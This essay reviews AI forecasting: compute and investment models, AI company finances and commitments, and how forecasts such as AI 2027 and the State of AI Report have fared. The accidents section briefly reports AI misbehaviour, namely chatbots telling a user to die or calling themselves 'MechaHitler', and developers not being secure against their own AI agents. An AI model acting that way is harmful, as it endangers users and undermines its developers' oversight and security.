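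By a rough calculation, such a run is a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If 25,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed, they would do 10^26 operations in about four months. At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's operating expenses for the third quarter. Anthropic spends nearly all its money on other things, such as running models for customers, experiments and staff.

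Kaplan's figures mean that the size of the final training run has become a poor measure of a model's ability. Kaplan even thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, and that this would not limit the pace of its research. But investment still matters. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need a great deal of it for experiments and for producing training data.

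A forecast based on the size of the largest training run would have predicted little progress in a period when companies kept their runs at about the same size, but progress was fast. Using effective compute, which adjusts computing power for algorithmic efficiency, fixes this problem, but partly by definition. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency by measuring how much less computing power a new model needs to match an old one's scores, so the estimate rises if models improve while their training runs stay the same size. Effective compute can therefore describe past progress very well without making the next year's progress any easier to predict. A forecaster might do better to track a company's total computing power and how much of it goes to research.

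The disclosure also matters for law. California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, and many leading models may fall below it. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, calls the news really bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a smaller cluster is easier to hide. Vladimir Nesov replies there that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest may have used more. Nesov also thinks that even with better algorithms, a model as good as Claude Fable 5 might still take about 10^26 operations, which would give inspectors something to look for, at least for now.

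### Two models of investment

GATE, Epoch AI's March 2025 computer model of AI and the wider economy, includes the whole feedback loop between investment and output. Investment pays for chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output. An investor then decides how much of that output to consume and how much to reinvest in AI, based on expected returns. Increasing investment very quickly is expensive, so the investor can't build everything at once.

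Forecasters who treat investment as fixed can miss part of a policy's effect, because a rule that delays the use of AI can also slow investment. Suppose investors plan to build a $10 billion data centre because they expect it to earn $12 billion, in today's money, once AI can do a certain kind of work. If a new rule delays that work by two years and investors discount future earnings by 10% a year, the same earnings are worth 12/1.1^2, or about $9.9 billion, which is less than the data centre costs, so they would not build it.

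The investor in GATE's basic version knows what the returns will be, while real investors have to guess and often copy each other. GATE can therefore represent a sensible response to lower returns better than it can represent a panic.

The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, instead lets the forecaster enter the growth of computing power and staff, and calculates how quickly AI will take over AI research. In February 2026 the group used it to correct its scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which by itself would make this takeoff run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected training compute and the human workforce to grow more slowly in future, which would delay the start by about another half a year, to mid-2028, and the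 end by about another year, to mid-2030.

The group's forecasts have since moved by more than that for other reasons. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters' median dates for it were:

| Forecaster | Start of 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% range in August |
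|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added two ways to predict the milestone, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

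In the programming method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028. If the doubling time were eight months, they would take 34 months and the milestone would arrive in mid-2029.

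Lifland and colleagues also changed the model so that a better algorithm helps only after a developer has trained a new AI system with it. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. All the August dates assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so they exclude deliberate slowdowns.

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved by about two years in eight months, while the February correction for slower growth in computing and labour changed the forecast by a year at most. In this model, at least, uncertainty about which abilities AI needs and how quickly it is gaining them matters more than moderate changes in investment. The three forecasters use the same model and much of the same evidence, but the latest dates in their ranges are up to 40 years apart.

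### Could the money stop?

Anthropic's third-quarter accounts contain evidence for and against a funding collapse. Its revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17 billion, but operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. The loss looks worse than it is because expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The company also had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit. By comparison, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion for OpenAI.

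The larger danger is Anthropic's spending commitments, which total $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

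Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be about $90 billion a year, well above current revenue. One more quarter of 47% growth would raise revenue to $100 billion a year, enough to cover them and leave about $10 billion for everything else. The company can therefore afford the commitments if growth continues, but they would ruin it if growth stopped soon. Growth is already slowing. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year, whereas 47% a quarter is less than fivefold a year. Price cuts and discounts also cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

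One argument is that the commitments lock in the industry's course. A developer that has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them will keep using them. Suppliers have ordered equipment and started construction because of these contracts, and many of those data centres will open even if their first customer gets into trouble. If a developer goes bankrupt, rivals can rent its chips, probably at a discount, and the pace of AI progress may hardly change.

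The opposing argument is that commitments make a sharp stop possible because they prevent a developer from slowing down gradually. Suppose a developer expects revenue of $100 billion next year, has promised to pay $80 billion for computing power, and has $15 billion in other costs. If revenue comes in 20% low, an expected profit of $5 billion becomes a loss of $15 billion. The developer would then need to raise money just when investors had a reason to doubt it. If it couldn't pay, its suppliers would lose income that they may have borrowed against, and lenders would reassess every similar contract. With flexible contracts, the developer could have cut its computing bill by 20% as well and made $1 billion.

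Both arguments seem right, but for shocks of different sizes. Fixed commitments help keep developers building through a bad quarter that would otherwise have led them to cut back, but they also make a very large shortfall more damaging. A forecaster should therefore give less weight to a mild slowdown in investment and more to the possibilities that building continues nearly as planned or stops abruptly. Which is more likely depends mainly on revenue over the next year or two, since most of the payments are still to come.

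Even an abrupt stop in investment would not end AI progress. If a collapse halved both research labour and research computing, the formula Tadepalli uses implies that algorithms would improve half as fast. If it halved only labour, they would improve at 68% of their former speed. Developers would also have the models they had already trained, and could switch chips that had served lost customers to research, as long as someone paid for the electricity. CFG thought the AI industry had some features of a bubble, such as inflated valuations, but differed from earlier bubbles because the technology demonstrably worked and the leading companies had substantial revenue.

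### The industry's total and one company's fortunes

Total investment has been much easier to predict than any one company's finances. Between January and October 2026, the four biggest spenders raised their combined plans for the year by about 14%. OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend around $600 billion on computing power over several years, but by July the figure had risen 43% to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). By December, OpenAI's actual commitments were $750 billion through 2030, according to *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026). According to The Information, that expected cash burn is about 80% more than OpenAI had projected for the year. Comparing the four companies' one-year plans with OpenAI's multi-year plans is a little unfair to OpenAI, because spending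 is harder to plan over several years.

Total spending is easier to predict than one company's spending because one company's bad luck is often another's good luck, as when customers choose Claude over ChatGPT. But gains and losses don't offset each other when the same shock hits every company. Suppose ten companies plan to spend equal amounts, and each company's actual spending has a standard deviation of 40% around its plan. If the companies' deviations from plan are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 40%/√10, or about 13%. If the deviations have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 30%, and adding more companies would barely reduce it.

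AI companies depend on many of the same investors, chip makers and data-centre owners, and those suppliers rely on payments from a few developers. The commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI alone exceed $1.6 trillion, more than twice what the four biggest spenders plan to invest in 2026. A loss of confidence in either developer could therefore spread to the rest of the industry.

Total computing power is fairly predictable for the next two years or so because construction is already under way. A serious funding collapse in 2027 would mostly reduce the computing power that arrives in 2029 and later. Forecasts that far ahead need an explicit probability for such a collapse, because extending the trend assumes it won't happen.

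It is harder to forecast how a single company will do far in advance, although its accounts show what risks it faces. OpenAI needs new investors more urgently than Anthropic does, while Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing quickly. Someone reading both companies' accounts in December 2026 could tell what bad news would hurt each company most, but could not predict which company would get such news first.

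## Which kinds of forecast have come true

The target dates of many AI forecasts have now passed, so we can compare the details people predicted well with the ones they got wrong. The results can show that forecasters anticipated an outcome, but not whether developers could have changed it, because we can't observe what would have happened if developers had chosen differently.

### How fast reality is moving through *AI 2027*

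*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it gives numbers and dates for so many things. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over its research. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland expected slower progress, and his median for superhuman coding, the story's first big milestone, was 2030, about three years later than in the story.

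In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's numbers by their pace. In the simplest case,

pace = (time the scenario took to reach a level) / (time reality took to reach it).

OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario put valuations at $500 billion in June 2025, two months after its release. OpenAI reached that figure in October, six months after the release, so by this formula its valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace.

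The overall pace was about 65%, but this figure depends on how one combines the separate scores. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead combined the predictions within each category first, which gave 58–66%. This lowers the result because computing then counts as only one category. For example, if the seven computing predictions ran at 90% and the other eight, in four categories of two, ran at 60%, the average over predictions would be 74%, but the average over categories would be 66%.

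They preferred categories because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. The choice greatly affects the dates. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. This would take 36 months, until April 2028, at 58% of the scenario's pace, or 25 months, until May 2027, at 84%.

By July 2026 the estimate had risen to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%. The August figure isn't strictly comparable with February's, because the group had dropped some of the oldest predictions. It also included a survey measure of public concern about AI, which was the scenario's least accurate prediction. In the discussion of the August post, one of the forecasters concedes that they perhaps should have left this measure out, since the pace of AI progress doesn't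 depend on whether the public has noticed it.

The February grades also included a score of 17% for how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies. In a comment at the newsletter Second Thoughts, one author said this was mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point. After the scenario came out, METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and the team lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its old one for the beginning of the year, so several months of real improvement added almost nothing to the score.

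The grade for the same sort of speed-up reversed in November, when Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's latest work that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. That put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check the estimate. Tadepalli's adjustment for research computing would also reduce AI's share of the speed-up. Both grades are weak evidence of the scenario's accuracy because the speed-up is so hard to measure.

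### Spending, test scores and revenue

Forecasts of total spending have the best record. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted the scale of investment in 2026 two years ahead, and *AI 2027*'s forecasts of computing power were mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run.

A forecaster can predict AI spending accurately and still badly misjudge how much progress it will produce. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra built a model of when transformative AI would arrive. A commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's post quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra came close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But the model assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had taken the lower rate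 mainly from research on a single image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. She had said this was the part of the model she was least sure about.

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses:

| Quantity | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
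|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
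| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, though not quite as good as they look. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered after that had a much easier question. For SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts in both the survey and *AI 2027* were too high. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 74.5%.

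Although most respondents expected AI to advance quickly, as a group they underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The more optimistic respondents might have tripled that figure, but the result would still have been only $19.2 billion.

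*AI 2027* did better on revenue at first. It forecast $18 billion for the leading company in late 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It forecast $38 billion for September 2026, but Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion by then (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion in July.

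Aschenbrenner made one of the few revenue forecasts that looked too high. In 2024 he extrapolated that a single big technology company's AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The forecast seemed clearly wrong in the spring, but OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that figure almost on time, though neither did so alone, as the forecast required. Growth in revenue has been easy to foresee, but forecasts of the amount have often been wrong by a factor of nearly two within 18 months.

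Test scores are also harder to predict more than a year ahead. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks took part in a forecasting tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have since resolved. Four of them covered three AI tests and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On these four, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

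The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. So these forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general. One possible reason for the difference is that investors put far more money into AI than into carbon capture.

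Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

Todd's mistakes help explain why trends are hard to use for forecasting. In August 2025 he predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Progress had accelerated in 2024, but he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that going from 2% to 4% on a test can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

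Forecasters did worst on when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, an achievement that was not just a higher score on an existing test. In December 2024, the median guess of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054. Less than two years later, in November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician proved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude.

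### Rivals, open models and governments

*AI 2027* placed OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. The scenario did much better on China, placing its best models about six months behind. One version of the August regrade put this gap at four months and another at seven.

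A country's position may be easier to predict than a company's because it depends on the country's supply of chips, which changes slowly. A company can lose a two-month lead if a rival releases a model early.

*AI 2027* also doesn't name the leading company. It uses a fictional one, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real company, and graders have since compared OpenBrain's revenue with OpenAI's in 2025 and with Anthropic's in 2026. The same forecasts would have been less accurate if they had been about OpenAI by name. Leaving the leader unnamed is sensible in a scenario if the leader's identity doesn't matter much, but *AI 2027* can't get credit for predicting who would lead.

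The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, makes about ten predictions a year and grades them the next. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Some of the misses came from naming specific companies. One common type gets the trend right but the company wrong, and the report's clearest example is a prediction about Apple and on-device AI. The report also predicted chip-company mergers that never closed.

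The report claims more success at predicting technology companies than dealmakers and governments. Its scores by topic, which count a partial hit as half, only partly support this. Predictions about industry scored 75%, and those about investment and geopolitics scored 38% each. But policy scored 67%, slightly more than research at 63%, and policy and geopolitics together scored 55%. Only four predictions were about geopolitics, so changing one miss to a hit would raise that score by 25 points. The topic table also leaves out two of the 59 predictions it is supposed to cover.

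American limits on China's access to chips, which came in late 2022, are a good example of a government action that people predicted but could not date. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war within a year. In 2021 Kokotajlo's blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* placed American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024.

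Kokotajlo wrote that post more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, and lists the chip controls among the exceptions. AI also beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in late 2022, not 2025 as he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. The reviewer was one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*, so the review isn't independent. People also remember the post because it did well, and have forgotten most of the failed predictions from 2021.

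Forecasts about what governments would build have done worse so far. The American AGI project that Aschenbrenner expected has not appeared, though it isn't overdue yet. *AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would merge the country's AI efforts in mid-2026, and AI Futures Project accepts that this does not seem to have happened. The group adds that its members aren't experts on China and that they base this judgment on the fact that they would probably have heard about a merger.

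Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was to predict that open models would fade. A narrower version of the prediction, that the very best models would stay closed, is correct. But he also expected American companies' secrets to give the United States a lasting advantage, and Chinese developers now publish models only a few months behind the best. He did not foresee that several well-funded companies would decide to give away most of what they had built, a decision he could not have predicted from trends in computing power.

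### Accidents and public reaction

*AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A footnote excluded incidents that users had deliberately provoked. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had only partly provoked this, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could not decide whether it counted.

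AI 2027 correctly predicted that AI would become good at hacking, because it based this forecast on how companies train models to write code and use the web. It was too optimistic about defence. In the scenario, OpenBrain can keep out organised criminals and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. According to the August regrade, Anthropic and OpenAI probably haven't reached this level of security, since they aren't secure against their own AI agents.

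Respondents to the AI Digest's survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking and 65% for acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. The median was only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but that rating rose too. Many respondents correctly doubted that AI would invent new kinds of weapon, but they overlooked that a model could also reach the higher rating by giving useful help to people with only basic training.

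Forecasters have overestimated how people would react to AI. The survey's respondents expected public concern to rise about three times as high as it did, and propaganda has not become the problem that Kokotajlo described in his 2021 post. Forecasts of modest economic effects have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and he finds there hasn't been one. That forecast was easier, since it mostly assumed little would change.

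### Forecasts over decades

Most of these forecasts covered less than five years, but an AI transition could take longer. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked at forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. The forecasts were often too vague and rarely included a level of confidence. Open Philanthropy adds that people may stop measuring a quantity before the forecast falls due. This can happen within months. Nobody could answer a question in the AI Digest's survey about OpenAI's danger rating for persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

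*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few careful tests of long-range forecasts. It used predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would get nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues chose these questions because change was slow but not negligible, at between 5% and 25% over 25 years. Other questions would have been too hard to predict, such as who would be president in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb.

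Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting which countries would build nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting how borders would change. Accuracy declined on both topics the further ahead the forecasts were, and it declined faster on borders. A possible explanation is that a country needs years of visible work to build a bomb, so experts have something to observe. Training frontier AI takes chips and power stations, which are also visible years ahead.

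Tetlock and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. They admit that the study has serious weaknesses, including small samples, hurried answers and a crude definition of expertise.

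People making long forecasts often start from an event's chance over a short period and raise it too little for the longer one. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Someone who makes this mistake could be right about the next five years of AI and far too relaxed about the next 25.

There is no evidence yet that people who are good at short forecasts are also more reliable about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as those who expected it later.

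### Predictability by kind of detail

The last column of the table combines these results with the evidence about developers' choices, because the grades alone don't show whether a feature is robust or depends on those choices.

| Kind of detail | Forecast | What happened | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total inputs | Aschenbrenner, 2024: about $500 billion of investment in 2026 | Four companies alone plan $720–740 billion | Robust for about two years ahead |
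| Benchmark scores | Survey: 40% on FrontierMath and 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | 40.7% and 82% | Fairly robust for one year, much less so for three |
| Revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion for the top company in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Growth robust, amount unpredictable |
| Size of lead | *AI 2027*: rivals 3–9 months behind | 0–2 months among top American companies | Unpredictable between companies, steadier between countries |
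| Openness | Aschenbrenner, 2024: open models fade | They stayed within months of the best | Choice-dependent |
| Government action | Kokotajlo, 2021: chip export controls in mid-2024; Aschenbrenner, 2024: an American AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Controls in late 2022; no project so far | Some pressure to act is robust, but form and date are unpredictable |
| Incidents | *AI 2027*: no more extreme unprovoked ones in late 2025 | A disputed case in July 2025, then serious breaches in 2026 | Type partly choice-dependent, date and victim unpredictable |
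| Named winners | State of AI Report: Apple and on-device AI | Right trend, wrong company | Unpredictable |

Most of the details near the top of the table are totals or follow a steady trend. Revenue is an awkward case because it has grown steeply for years, and people who knew this still underestimated it.

Openness is the only row where a few companies' decisions clearly explain the forecaster's mistake, but investment depends on companies' choices too. It looks robust partly because no large company decided in 2024 to spend half as much. If all of them had, the forecast of total investment would also have failed.

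### How much the grades can prove

These forecasts are far from independent. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, and his group worked with Epoch AI to analyze the survey. More importantly, all the recent forecasts were about the same boom. If AI progress had stalled in 2025, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and most of the survey's respondents would all have been wrong about spending, test scores and revenue.

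The people who grade forecasts often have an interest in the result. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Its 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which gives a score between 20% and 70% depending on how the partial hits are counted. But self-grading isn't always generous. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from the autumn of 2025, put reality only about a month behind the scenario after six months. That is five months of progress in six, or 83% of the predicted pace, well above the 65% in AI 2027's self-assessment in February.

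Vague wording also makes a forecast hard to prove wrong. Aschenbrenner wrote that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. AI did so on exams long ago, but whether it has done so at work depends on the job and on what "outpace" means. Graded forecasts will therefore include too many about money and test scores, which come with figures, and too few about power or safety.

Finally, a forecast can affect what it predicts. Investors who believed that spending on AI would double every year had a reason to invest early, which would help the forecast come true. Warnings can have the opposite effect. Lifland and colleagues give dates that assume no deliberate slowdown, but they are also urging companies to pause. If companies do pause, the assumption will be false and nobody will be able to test the dates.
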